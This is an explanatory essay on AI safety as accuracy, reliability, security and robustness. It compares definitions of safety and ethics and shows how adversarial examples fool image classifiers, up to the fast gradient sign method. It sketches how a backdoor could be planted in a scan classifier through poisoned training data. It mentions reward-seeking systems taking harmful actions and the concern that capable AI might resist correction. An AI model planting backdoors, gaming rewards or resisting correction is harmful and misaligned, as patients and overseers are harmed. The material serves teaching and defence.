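# AI safety as accuracy, reliability, security and robustness, and the defence of classifiers against adversarial inputs

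## What do accuracy, reliability, security and robustness mean as goals of AI safety?

AI safety is the work of keeping artificial intelligence systems from causing harm. Writers disagree about how much the term covers. Under one influential definition, which is narrow and technical, a safe system is accurate, reliable, secure and robust, while fairness, accountability and social impact belong to other parts of AI ethics. Adversarial attacks are the hardest test of those four goals. In such an attack, someone makes a small malicious change to an input, such as a photograph or an email, and an otherwise accurate system gets it wrong.

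The definition comes from David Leslie, an ethicist at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Leslie wrote *Understanding artificial intelligence ethics and safety* (2019) for people who run public-sector AI projects, so his definitions are short, practical and free of mathematics. The Institute published the guide with two government bodies, the Office for Artificial Intelligence and the Government Digital Service, as the UK's official public-sector guidance on the subject. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, then used the same four goals in guidance it wrote with the Institute. The ICO's *What goes into an explanation?* describes six types of explanation that an organisation can give for a decision made with the help of AI. One type covers what the organisation did to make the system accurate, reliable,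 secure and robust, though the ICO says the choice of types depends on the context. Leslie has described the 2019 guidance as widely used, according to UKAuthority's *Turing Institute produces public sector tools for ethical AI*.

### Classifiers, training and testing

Adversarial attacks most often target classifiers, which are models that assign each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For example, a classifier might label a medical scan "disease" or "healthy", a message "spam" or "not spam", or a photograph as one of a thousand kinds of object. Nearly all modern classifiers are built with machine learning, which the Alan Turing Institute's *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice* (2024) describes as an approach that finds patterns in training data and uses them to predict outcomes for new cases.

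Developers begin with a collection of examples whose right answers, called labels, they already know. For scans, a radiologist might supply the labels. Developers train the model on the larger part of the collection, the training data. The model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers called parameters, sometimes billions of them. The training procedure repeatedly feeds in an example, compares the model's output with the label, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. Developers keep the rest of the collection, the test data, out of training so that it can represent the inputs the classifier will meet in use. A model that has only memorised its training examples does badly on the test data. Many teams also hold back validation data for choosing between versions of the model, so that they don't use the test data until the end.

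A classifier computes a score for each class and gives the class with the highest score as its answer. Systems commonly rescale the scores to add up to one, for example 0.97 for "healthy" and 0.03 for "disease". Rescaling does not guarantee that answers with a score of 0.97 are right 97% of the time, although people often read the scores as the model's confidence. With two classes, developers can also set a threshold instead of using the highest score, so that the system reports disease whenever the disease score exceeds 0.1.

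A model's parameters normally don't change after training. Leslie describes the result as a fixed mapping from inputs to outputs, and several of the risks he lists follow from this.

### The four definitions

Leslie's guide defines accuracy as the share of examples for which a model gives the correct output; the rest is the error rate. How much error is acceptable may depend on the model's use or on a benchmark established in the field.

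Reliability means that a system behaves "exactly as its designers intended and anticipated". Leslie calls it a measure of consistency and ties it to the specifications the system was programmed to carry out.

Security means that even while someone is attacking the system, nobody without authorisation can modify or damage its parts, authorised users can still reach and use it, and private information stays private. Computer security specialists call these properties integrity, availability and confidentiality.

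Leslie describes robustness as the goal that a system "functions reliably and accurately under harsh conditions". These conditions include interference by an adversary, mistakes by the people who implement the system, and "skewed goal-execution" by a system that learns through trial and error.

Reliability is harder to define for machine learning than for conventional software, which has a written specification that engineers can check the program against. No one writes down what a diseased scan looks like pixel by pixel. The designers supply labelled examples instead, and the intended answer on a new scan is roughly what a competent radiologist would give. So for a classifier, much of reliability is accuracy, with consistency added.

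Engineers also use the word "safety" differently. *Challenges of Reliability Assessment and Enhancement in Autonomous Systems* (2019) treats reliability as a matter of how often a system fails, and safety as a matter of whether it fails in a safe way, so a system can have either without the other. A scan reader that often breaks down but then passes its patients to a doctor is unreliable but fairly safe, whereas one that never breaks down but misses every tumour is reliable and unsafe. Carnegie Mellon University's lecture slides *Safety* define safety as preventing failures that lead to death, serious injury, severe damage to property, or harm to the environment or society, and treat it as a property of whole systems. Leslie's four goals mostly describe the model, although he also asks for oversight and control once the system is running. A team could therefore meet all four goals and still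 build a dangerous system around the model.

### Why accuracy alone misleads

Suppose a hospital has 10,000 scans, of which 100 show a disease. A classifier that labels every scan "healthy" is right about 9,900 of them, so it is 99% accurate even though it misses all 100 scans that show the disease.

By comparison, a screening classifier flags 300 scans as diseased. Of those, 90 are diseased and 210 are false alarms. The classifier misses the other 10 diseased scans.

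| | Always "healthy" | Screening classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Diseased scans found, of 100 | 0 | 90 |
| False alarms | 0 | 210 |
| Accuracy | 99.0% | 97.8% |
| Precision | undefined | 30% |
| Recall | 0% | 90% |
| Total cost, if a miss costs 50 and a false alarm 1 | 5,000 | 710 |

The classifier that always answers "healthy" has the higher accuracy, but precision and recall show why it is useless. Precision is the share of flagged cases that really are diseased, which is 90 out of 300 for the other classifier. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of diseased cases that are flagged, which is 90 out of 100 for that classifier. The classifier that always answers "healthy" has a recall of zero, and its precision is undefined because it never flags anything.

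Cost-weighted error weights each kind of mistake by how serious it is. If a missed case counts 50 times as much as a false alarm, the screening classifier has a far lower weighted error. The exact ratio hardly matters here, because the screening classifier does better whenever a missed case counts more than about 2.3 times as much as a false alarm, and few people would dispute that it does for a serious disease. In other uses, someone has to choose the ratio before anyone can say which classifier performs better.

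Leslie recommends both remedies: a metric for total cost where some errors matter more than others, and precision and recall where the event is rare. His definition of recall is standard, but his definition of precision is looser. It counts correct detections of frequent outcomes as well as rare ones, which makes it closer to accuracy. Precision and recall are easy to confuse. The Alan Turing Institute's course page *Transparency and Explainability* gives "maximising precision to reduce the risk of false negatives" as an example of good practice, but recall, not precision, accounts for false negatives, or missed cases. A team that followed the advice would probably raise the threshold to flag only the surest cases, and would therefore miss more patients.

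High overall accuracy can also hide failures in rare situations of any kind. A textbook chapter from Carnegie Mellon University describes how developers of autonomous vehicles try to anticipate sinkholes, odd road layouts and works of art made out of traffic lights. These appear so seldom in ordinary test data that failing on all of them would barely lower overall accuracy, so the chapter recommends assembling separate sets of test data for them.

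### Five risks

Leslie lists concept drift and brittleness as threats to accuracy and reliability, and adversarial attack, data poisoning and misdirected reinforcement learning as threats to security and robustness.

Concept drift occurs because a trained model's parameters stay fixed while the world its data describes keeps changing. Leslie uses the term for any change in the underlying data over time, though many researchers reserve it for cases where the right answer for a given input changes. The broader term is distribution shift, which means a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, with no attacker involved. The shift can be sudden, as when a hospital starts using a new scanner.

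A team that monitors only accuracy can also miss drift. Say the disease becomes ten times rarer, so that only 10 scans in 10,000 show it. The screening classifier still catches nine in ten of the diseased scans and raises a false alarm on about 2% of the healthy ones. It now flags around 221 scans, of which 9 are diseased. Precision has dropped from 30% to about 4%, while accuracy has risen from 97.8% to 97.9%. Leslie advises teams to expect such changes and to have a plan for detecting them and limiting the damage.

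Brittleness is the tendency of a model to fail badly on unfamiliar inputs. In 2019, Leslie described this problem in deep neural networks, the many-layered models behind most image classifiers, which set their parameters using training examples repeated many times. He attributed their mistakes to a lack of context and common sense, and said the models' complexity may leave those mistakes unexplained. He worried most about driverless transport and medical decisions, where input changes too small to detect could cause serious failures.

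In an adversarial attack, the attacker deliberately alters an input, often imperceptibly, so that the model misclassifies it. Leslie gives the examples of a panda that a model labels as a gibbon and a stop sign that it reads as a speed limit sign, both with extremely high confidence. He notes that spam filters and malware detectors are also vulnerable to such attacks. In his guide, he points teams towards two kinds of defence: hardening the model and detecting attacks as they happen.

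A lecture for the University of Edinburgh's *Case Studies in AI Ethics* (2026) distinguishes data poisoning, which tampers with the data used to train a model, from adversarial examples, which are given to a finished model in use. The poisoner may want to make the model worse in general or wrong in one chosen way. Leslie singles out the backdoor, a hidden flaw that leaves the model working normally until it receives an input the attacker has prepared. To plant one in the screening classifier, an attacker could add a small mark to the corner of some diseased training scans and label them "healthy", so that the model learns to associate the mark with health. Ordinary test scans don't carry the mark, so accuracy, precision and recall could all look fine, and the attacker could later make a diseased scan pass as healthy by adding the mark.

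Poisoning is possible because developers often rely on data they do not control. Leslie mentions the internet, social media, networked devices, and outside workers paid to label examples. He recommends learning the current methods for filtering out poisoned data but does not think they are enough. He also asks teams to look after the quality of their data from collection onwards.

Misdirected reinforcement learning is a risk for systems that learn by trial and error. Such a system acts, receives a numerical reward that its designers have defined, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more. Leslie worries that the course of action with the highest reward may be a harmful one that the designers did not foresee and so did not rule out. He suggests extensive simulation before release, continuous monitoring, more interpretable systems, and built-in ways for people to override the system or shut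 it down. An ordinary classifier does not run this risk because it takes no actions in the world.

### Where the goals overlap

Leslie puts misdirected reinforcement learning under security and robustness, although it involves no attacker and fits at least as well under reliability. Leslie's definition of reliability also treats keeping to a specification and doing what the designers intended as the same thing. A system that maximises exactly the reward its designers wrote down has kept to its specification, even if it hasn't done what they intended.

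Brittleness and adversarial attack also overlap, because in both a tiny change to an input can produce a large error. This weakness threatens accuracy and reliability when the error is accidental, and security and robustness when someone causes it deliberately.

A system can stay secure while its robustness fails. An attacker who submits a doctored scan has not changed the classifier's parameters, taken the service offline or read anyone's records, so on a literal reading of Leslie's definition only robustness has failed. Data poisoning is a clearer breach of security, because it corrupts the information used to train the model. Security can also fail on its own, since stealing a model through its public interface does not make that model less accurate. The Edinburgh lecture covers this kind of theft, and quotes Anthropic's allegation that other companies used 24,000 fraudulent accounts and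 more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude to improve their own models.

Other sources group these concepts differently. An online taxonomy, *Safety and Robustness*, starts from an older convention in which safety covers threats without malicious intent and security covers intentional ones. It lists adversarial attack and data poisoning as the areas where this distinction has blurred. In the UK government's AI risk toolkit, the Central Digital and Data Office (CDDO) places data poisoning under security and reserves "technical robustness" for data quality, reliability and performance in unexpected situations.

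Leslie defines robustness as reliability and accuracy under harsh conditions, so testing it means measuring the same performance again in those conditions. A claim that a classifier is robust therefore means little until someone says which conditions. For adversarial attacks, researchers report two figures, which can differ greatly. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack, with a stated limit on how much the attacker may change the inputs.

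### How the Institute has restated the list

*AI Safety in Practice* (2024), by Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, is the sixth of eight workbooks in the Institute's series for the public sector. It lists the core components of AI safety as reliability, performance, robustness and security. "Performance" replaces "accuracy", which fits the example of the scans, since precision, recall and cost are all measures of performance. The change may be little more than a new label. Leslie's heading in 2019 was already "Accuracy and Performance Metrics", and the workbook's introduction still uses the phrase "accuracy and performance" in describing its best practices. Leslie and colleagues also want models to be reproducible and interpretable, but they don't include either quality among the four core components.

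The definitions had changed only slightly by the previous autumn. *Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework for AI systems* (2022), a proposal from the Institute, keeps the 2019 wording for robustness and for the core of reliability almost unchanged. The Alan Turing Institute's *Process Based Governance in Action* (2023), a guide for the Department for Business and Trade, revised the definitions more fully in October 2023. The definition of security is nearly the same. Robustness now applies under "harsh or uncertain conditions", which makes more room for accidents alongside attacks. The definition of reliability adds a sentence on the need for relevant, high-quality data. The definition of accuracy keeps the advice on weighing the consequences of errors and adds a warning that performance may change with scale, but it drops the passage on precision and recall. That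 is a loss, because a civil servant with only the 2023 text would find nothing in the definition about rare events, where accuracy is most misleading.

The largest addition is a fifth entry, "safety". It goes beyond "the mere operational safety of the system" to cover the context and impact of long-term use, and it recommends involving users and other affected people to protect their human rights. In 2019 Leslie had covered most of this outside the safety section, under the assessment of a project's social impact.

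## How does safety in this sense differ from AI ethics?

Leslie's four goals are about whether a system works properly. He deals separately with whether anyone should build it, whom it affects and who answers for it, under social impact, fairness, accountability and transparency. He treats safety as one part of AI ethics, so this is not strictly a division between safety and ethics. Other writers define the scope of safety differently, and their definitions determine whether a biased face recogniser or a hacked car counts as a safety problem.

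### Where Leslie draws the line

Leslie organises his guide around the principles of fairness, accountability, sustainability and transparency. Sustainability has two parts: a system's effect on people and society, and its "technical sustainability or safety", which consists of accuracy, reliability, security and robustness.

Teams examine social effects through a Stakeholder Impact Assessment, a set of written questions that they answer before building the system, before launching it, and at intervals afterwards. In the first round, they decide whether the project is ethically permissible. They consider which groups are most vulnerable, whether the outcome the system optimises for is fair, and how the system might affect people's autonomy, privacy and equal treatment under the law. Measuring a model's accuracy could not answer those questions. For technical safety, teams test and monitor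 the system, and record how well their work meets the four goals at each stage.

The other three principles apply alongside these. Fairness requires at least that a system does not harm people through biased or discriminatory outcomes. Accountability requires that identifiable people can answer for every stage of the work and that others can audit it. Transparency requires that the team can explain and justify both the process and the result. In Leslie's scheme, accountability and transparency govern the whole project, while fairness and sustainability are qualities of the system that its designers must answer for. Safety is part of sustainability, so it is also a quality of the system, as fairness is.

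Safety and ethics overlap in a few places. The impact assessment includes a question on whether the team has considered "risks to individual health and safety", so what most people would call the safety question is treated as a social one. Leslie lists outdated data under safety, as concept drift, and under fairness, because a model trained on old data about society may be biased against groups whose circumstances have changed. The impact assessment covers outdated data again after launch.

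A team that used the whole guide would lose nothing by this, since it would meet the same problem more than once. The problem arises when someone takes the four goals out of the guide and treats them as everything that safe AI requires. In its later workbooks, the Alan Turing Institute moved "Technical Safety" out from under sustainability and made it a separate component alongside fairness and accountability, though the series is still called *AI Ethics and Governance in Practice*.

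### Accidents and attacks

Leslie's list covers both accidents and attacks, which Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) separate in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*. They define safety as a system's ability to avoid causing unintended harm, and security as its ability to withstand intentional attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. Under these definitions, accuracy and reliability belong to safety. Robustness falls under safety when a system has to cope with a new hospital scanner, and under security when it has to cope with a doctored scan. Bias, which Leslie puts under fairness, becomes part of safety, because a biased system can harm people without anyone intending it.

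Their best argument is that accidents and attacks call for different tools. The sender of a message can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the message's contents, which the recipient recomputes to detect changes caused by noise on the line. A checksum is useless against a forger, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match, so stopping the forger requires a code that depends on a secret key. Similarly, a classifier that works well on blurred or poorly lit images may still fail against someone trying to fool it.

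*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) describes the difference between safety and security mathematically. Many safety problems amount to minimising the average error over a fairly stable range of natural inputs. Security problems are min-max games, in which the defender tries to minimise an error that the attacker is trying to maximise. Suppose a classifier gets one in 10,000 randomly arriving inputs wrong. An attacker who finds a bad input can submit it every time, which raises the error rate on the attacker's inputs to 100%. If the defender corrects the classifier's error on that input, the attacker looks for another.

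Other fields have long separated safety from security. States negotiated nuclear safety, which concerns accidents, separately from nuclear security, which concerns malicious acts. American research funders have made the same distinction. Qi and colleagues point out that a National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems explicitly excluded work on securing them against adversaries, while DARPA, the US defence research agency, ran a separate programme on defences against adversarial attacks. A researcher who studied such attacks would therefore have been working on safety by Leslie's definition but ineligible for the Foundation's safety money. Qi and colleagues worry that the same confusion could affect legislation. If academics call for "AI safety" rules and assume these cover attacks, policymakers who use the term more narrowly may leave attacks out.

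Qi and colleagues also separate safety from security by what needs protecting. Safety protects the world from the system, and security protects the system from attackers. If someone alters a stop sign and a driverless car crashes, the classifier's error is a security failure and the crash is a safety failure. For adversarial attacks, this distinction works better than sorting by intention alone, because it explains why security is often a precondition for safety. It also covers attacks that hurt nobody. If someone tricks a chatbot into giving bomb-making instructions that wouldn't work, the world is no less safe, but the chatbot's safeguards have still failed.

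### All harms, or only catastrophes?

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue for a much wider definition. On their view, a research project belongs to AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from the development and deployment of AI, so work on bias, privacy and misinformation counts. They think a good definition should explain what recognised safety research has in common and help to reduce harm.

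They reject the idea that AI safety is a branch of safety engineering, which identifies hazards, estimates their likelihood and manages the risk. That definition would exclude philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would have reasons to seek power, and proposals to license the largest models, even though both aim to prevent harm. Under it, a developer could also claim to be committed to safety while ignoring any danger that engineering methods don't address.

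Leslie's definition is close to the engineering view, but the objection only partly applies to it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini are defining a research field, and they care about its boundary because it affects who gets funding and whom governments consult. Leslie was writing for project teams, who also had to work through fairness and social impact. A hospital buying an AI system to read scans does not need a theory of power-seeking machines. The objection is more serious when a funder or government body adopts the four goals as the full scope of AI safety, since it might then never hear from experts on bias.

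Harding and Kirk-Giannini also reject a definition that centres on catastrophic harm from future systems. This definition is common among researchers who work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend. Its supporters expect AI systems to act for longer and longer without supervision. They argue that a capable system with the wrong goal might gather resources and resist correction, and that people might get no second chance. Extinction would be permanent, unlike the use of a biased hiring tool, which a company can withdraw. Max Tegmark, cofounder of the Future of Life Institute, has said that once humanity is extinct "all these other issues cease to even matter".

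That is a good reason to give catastrophes a great deal of weight, but not to exclude other harms from the subject. As Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply, work on catastrophic risk would still come first under their definition if it did the most to reduce harm, but its priority would no longer be automatic. They add that large and small harms often share a cause, as when language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text they learned from.

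However, their argument has a gap. They compare three imaginary research communities and stipulate that the one with the broad definition chooses projects purely by how much harm each is likely to prevent. This assumption almost guarantees that this community prevents the most harm. A real community with such a broad remit might choose badly or divide its effort among too many projects.

In *Whose Safety?*, Silva and Oduro (2026) criticise the catastrophic definition on different grounds, arguing that it determines whose suffering counts. They note that most of the leading AI developers' frameworks for when to restrict a model have triggers for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but none for racial discrimination. NVIDIA's and Cohere's frameworks are exceptions.

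To see whether research follows the same pattern, Silva and Oduro used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten conferences between 2020 and 2025 by title and abstract. Safety papers rose from 0.5% of the total to 6.4%, overtaking ethics papers at 6.0%. Of the 2,182 safety papers, none named Black communities and only 11% mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

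The gap between 11% and 78% is partly a result of the definitions. Silva and Oduro defined ethics papers as research on harm to people and groups, and did not count mentions of catastrophic risk or "harmful content" as mentions of harm to people. Several papers on toxicity and hate-speech classifiers are stronger evidence of a difference between the two fields. Companies use these classifiers to make their products safer, but the papers found that they harmed speakers of African American English, and presented this as a problem of ethics, not of safety.

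Silva and Oduro's classification also shows how much the meaning of "safety" has changed since 2019. They used the catastrophic definition because it governs developers' frameworks, and they put the robustness of narrow models, such as image classifiers, in a third category outside both safety and ethics. Most of what Leslie meant by safety therefore falls outside their definition. But the catastrophic definition also describes safety research poorly, since only 28 of the 2,182 safety papers were mainly about controlling AI systems, detecting deception, testing for dangerous capabilities or biological risk.

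### How far apart are the two communities?

"Safety" and "ethics" are also names for two groups of researchers. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured how often the groups work together. They searched 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 for 114 safety terms and 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard papers that were mainly about something else, which left 6,442. In their instructions to the model, they described safety as the technical work of making advanced AI robust, reliable and true to its designers' intentions. This is close to Leslie's definition but leaves out conventional cybersecurity.

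Of these papers, 2,874 contained only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms, and 609 both. Roytburg and Miller then mapped co-authorship among the 4,564 authors with at least two papers. They found that 83.1% of collaborations were within one community, significantly more than in randomised versions of the network. However, 51% of these authors had used terms from both lists somewhere in their work, so many don't belong wholly to either community.

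We can learn very little about safety and ethics in particular from Roytburg and Miller's best-known figure. According to the abstract, 5% of papers are responsible for more than 85% of the connections between the communities, a claim they kept in the version published in July 2026. The detailed results are about authors instead. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%, because a few prolific people connect the whole network, whatever they work on.

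The distances between researchers are also less clear-cut than the headline finding. Within five steps of co-authorship, 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. But only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were connected, so by this measure they are slightly further from each other than from safety researchers. Co-authorship also misses some influence between researchers, since people may read and use the work of others they never write with.

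Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, examined 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier dataset and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model scored how much each paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the ideas of both. By these scores, 95.4% of the papers were "disengaged". Of the other 163, 72 set the two fields side by side without really connecting them, 59 tried to bridge them, and 32 attacked the other field.

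The 95.4% figure probably makes the divide look more hostile than it is. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage with the other field, but their scoring also counts papers that had no reason to mention it. Someone who publishes a faster adversarial attack, for example, may have nothing to say about fairness. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also exclude "sociotechnical" safety research, which draws on social science and is where one would expect to find links between the two fields.

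Their result on robustness is harder to dismiss. None of the 59 bridging papers dealt with robustness and adversarial resilience, compared with 20.19% of the disengaged papers. At that rate, about twelve of the bridging papers would have. So adversarial attacks are one of the subjects on which the two communities are least connected, even though they share some of the underlying problems. Both study distribution shift, for example, but safety researchers look at how it reduces performance and ethics researchers at how it affects fairness.

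Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want joint research on how the two fields' safeguards interfere with each other, but they do not argue for merging the communities. Separate groups can pursue independent ideas that a forced synthesis might dilute. Harding and Kirk-Giannini do not consider this advantage.

### Two test cases

Suppose a company tests a face recogniser on 10,000 people, 9,000 from one ethnic group and 1,000 from another. It misidentifies 1% of the larger group and 20% of the smaller one. That makes 90 mistakes plus 200, so its overall accuracy is 97.1%. Real systems have shown similar patterns. Silva and Oduro cite Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, who documented unequal error rates in commercial face analysis in 2018.

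This is a failure of both safety and fairness. The recogniser is unreliable, since its designers presumably meant it to work for everyone, and discriminatory, since it makes most of its mistakes on one group. Both problems may well have the same cause: too few training photographs of the smaller group. Measuring accuracy separately for each group would reveal the problem, and better data would probably reduce it.

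Even so, a system can improve on one goal without improving on the other. The company could raise overall accuracy to 98% by perfecting the recogniser for the larger group, without helping anyone in the smaller one. It could also equalise the error rates by making the system wrong about 20% of people in each group, which would help no one. A team needs both goals to rule out both of these changes.

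In the second case, a government builds a recogniser to identify peaceful protesters for arrest. The system is equally accurate for every group, does what its designers intended, resists tampering and works in the rain. Meeting all four goals makes it more harmful to the protesters. If one of them wears glasses with a pattern designed to fool the classifier, she is an adversary in the technical sense, and a more robust system is more likely to identify her. A team that followed the rest of Leslie's guide should abandon the project at the first impact assessment.

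The rival definitions treat this case differently. On a literal reading of Lin and colleagues, it is neither a safety problem nor a security problem, because the harm is intended and nobody has attacked the system. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's definition covers the harm to the protesters. But they leave questions of power and legitimacy outside safety, so it would still be a separate question whether the government should have such a tool at all, even if it never misused it.

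| | Attacker alters an input | Errors fall mostly on one group | Owner uses the system unjustly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leslie | Safety | Safety and fairness | Social impact |
| Lin and colleagues | Security | Safety | Neither safety nor security |
| Harding and Kirk-Giannini | Safety | Safety | Safety, except for questions of legitimacy |
| Catastrophic-risk definition | Safety only for highly capable systems | Ethics | Safety only if catastrophic |

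### What the technical definition gains and leaves out

The main advantage of Leslie's definition is that teams can turn much of it into measurable targets. A hospital can require a scan reader to find 90% of diseased scans, or to keep a certain accuracy under a specified attack, and anyone with access to the model can check whether it does. People who disagree about whether the police should use face recognition can still agree on how often a particular system is wrong. According to Roytburg and Miller, engineers often complain that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague to build into a model.

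Measurability does not separate safety from ethics, because error rates for different groups, a standard concern of fairness research, are just as measurable as overall accuracy. The technical goals also involve value judgements. Someone has to decide, for example, how many false alarms to accept to avoid one missed tumour, and which attacks a system must withstand. Lin and colleagues warn that training a model to resist attacks may make it less accurate or less fair on ordinary inputs, so a team that measured only robustness could record an improvement while making the system worse for some users.

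The definition leaves out the purpose of a system, how its errors fall across groups, and what people can do when it wrongs them. Leslie covers these elsewhere in his guide. A supplier who advertises a product as "safe" because it meets the four goals may not have considered any of them, so a buyer would have to ask about each.

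## How does an adversarial attack fool a classifier?

An attacker fools a classifier by searching for a small change to an input that makes the model score a wrong class highest. *Can We Rely on AI?* (2023) gives a typical example. SqueezeNet, an 18-layer network trained on more than a million photographs, correctly labels a photograph "golden retriever". An attack program with access to the network's inner workings then alters the photograph so slightly that people see no difference, and SqueezeNet labels it "cabbage butterfly". The program came from a demonstration for the software package MATLAB, and the only significant edit was to change the target from "great white shark" to "cabbage butterfly".

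### The formal definition

To a classifier, an image is a list of numbers, x, with one number for each colour value of each pixel, scaled to run from 0 to 1. CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as "cat", "ship" and "truck". Its images have 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values each, so x has 3,072 entries. Let f(x) be the class that the classifier gives, and suppose that it is correct. An adversarial example is an input x + δ for which

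f(x + δ) ≠ f(x) and ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here δ is the change, ‖δ‖ is its size under some norm, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Every entry of x + δ must also stay between 0 and 1 so that the result is a valid image.

Researchers mostly measure the size of a change to an image with one of two norms. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one value. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance between the two images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The two norms can rank the same changes differently. Switching a single colour value from 0 to 1 has size 1 under both norms, but changing all 3,072 values of a 32×32 colour image by 8/255 has an L∞ size of 0.031 and an L2 size of 1.74. An L∞ limit therefore suits faint changes spread over the whole picture, while an L2 limit also lets the attacker concentrate the change in a few places.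 Some researchers use a third measure, L0, which counts the altered pixels regardless of how much each one changes.

By convention, the budget for CIFAR-10 is usually 8/255 in the L∞ norm. Image files normally store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may raise or lower each value by up to eight levels, about 3% of the range. A budget is supposed to be small enough that the image's true class stays the same, so any other answer from the classifier is a mistake.

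A robustness test is meaningless if the attacker's budget, the most it may change each value in a picture, is too large. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) point out in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* that an attacker with a budget above 0.5 can turn every picture into the same uniform grey. An earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7, but only because it tested a single weak attack. No classifier could really achieve that accuracy against every attack the budget allows.

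### What the attacker wants and knows

A threat model specifies the attacker's budget, goal and knowledge. An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier outputs any wrong class, while a targeted attack must produce a class the attacker has chosen, as with the cabbage butterfly. The distinction disappears for a spammer facing a two-class filter, which has only one wrong answer, but it matters a good deal when there are more classes. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, attacked a CIFAR-10 classifier with every wrong class as the target. The average L2 change was 0.17 for the easiest class, 0.33 for a randomly chosen one and 0.51 for the hardest.

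In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's architecture and parameters and can calculate how each input value affects the scores. In a black-box attack, the attacker can at most submit inputs and observe the answers. The US standards agency NIST (2025) also describes gray-box attacks, in which the attacker might know the architecture but not the parameters.

NIST studies attacks with white-box access because they test a system against the worst case. Carlini and Wagner also consider white-box access a realistic assumption even when a company keeps its model private, because an attacker can train a substitute for the model and attack that. If anyone can download a model, an attacker already has white-box access to it.

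### A linear example

The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a linear classifier, which multiplies each input value by a weight and adds the results. Suppose one separates ships from trucks in CIFAR-10 images. A positive score s means "ship" and a negative score means "truck". The formula 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) converts the score into a confidence that the picture shows a ship. Each of the 3,072 weights is either +0.01 or −0.01. A picture of a ship scores 0.5, which gives a confidence of 62%.

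The attacker lowers every value that has a positive weight by 8/255 and raises every value that has a negative weight by the same amount. Each change lowers the score by only about 0.0003, but all 3,072 together lower it by 0.96. The score falls to −0.46, the confidence in "ship" drops to 39%, and the classifier outputs "truck".

If someone instead changes every value by 8/255 in a random direction, about half the changes raise the score and half lower it, so they nearly cancel. The typical net shift in the score is 0.01 × 8/255 × √3,072, or about 0.017.

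| Change to the image | Typical shift in score | Score | Confidence in "ship" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.50 | 62% |
| Every value by 8/255, in random directions | 0.017 up or down | 0.48 to 0.52 | About 62% |
| Every value by 8/255, against its weight's sign | 0.96 down | −0.46 | 39% |

Both altered images are equally far from the original under either norm, yet one shift is 55 times as large as the other. For a random change to carry this picture over the boundary, its effect would have to be almost 29 times the typical size, which practically never happens. The attacker doesn't even need the full budget, since five levels per value would be enough. (The example assumes that no value is so close to 0 or 1 that the attacker runs out of room.)

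*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) makes this argument. With n inputs and weights of average size m, the attacker can shift the score by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs while the L∞ size of the change stays at ε. Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%. At a budget of 0.25, the error rate rose to 99%. That budget is far larger than 8/255, but the digits are nearly black and white, and people can still read them after the attack.

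### From closest images to the fast gradient sign method

A neural network has no single weight for each input value, so the attacker uses the gradient instead. Training relies on a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's output is, and on backpropagation, which calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each parameter. Backpropagation can do the same for each input value. The attacker keeps the parameters fixed and uses the resulting gradient to adjust the image.

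Attacks on classifiers are older than this technique. NIST traces attacks on linear spam filters to 2004. In 2013, two groups independently used gradients to construct adversarial inputs. One, led by Battista Biggio, attacked linear models and small neural networks. The other attacked the deep networks that had recently become the best image classifiers, and coined the term "adversarial examples". Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the closest image to x that the network would assign to a chosen class t. They wanted to

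minimise ‖δ‖₂ subject to f(x + δ) = t.

Finding the smallest change that makes the network choose class t is hard to do exactly, so the attack instead minimises the sum of two terms: the size of the change multiplied by a constant c, and the network's loss for class t. A large c favours a small change, and a small c favours reaching the target. The attack repeats this for different values of c, each time using a standard optimisation method called L-BFGS.

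The method worked on every image tested. It made AlexNet, a well-known network of the time, label photographs of various objects as "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two levels out of 255.

They also compared their changes with random noise. They added noise with a standard deviation of 1, as large as the whole range of pixel values, to handwritten digits. People could hardly read the noisy digits, but the classifier still got 51% right. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 made it get every digit wrong. The gap between random and chosen directions in the linear example therefore also appears in a trained network.

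L-BFGS was slow. A year later, Goodfellow and colleagues published the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs only one gradient calculation:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y)).

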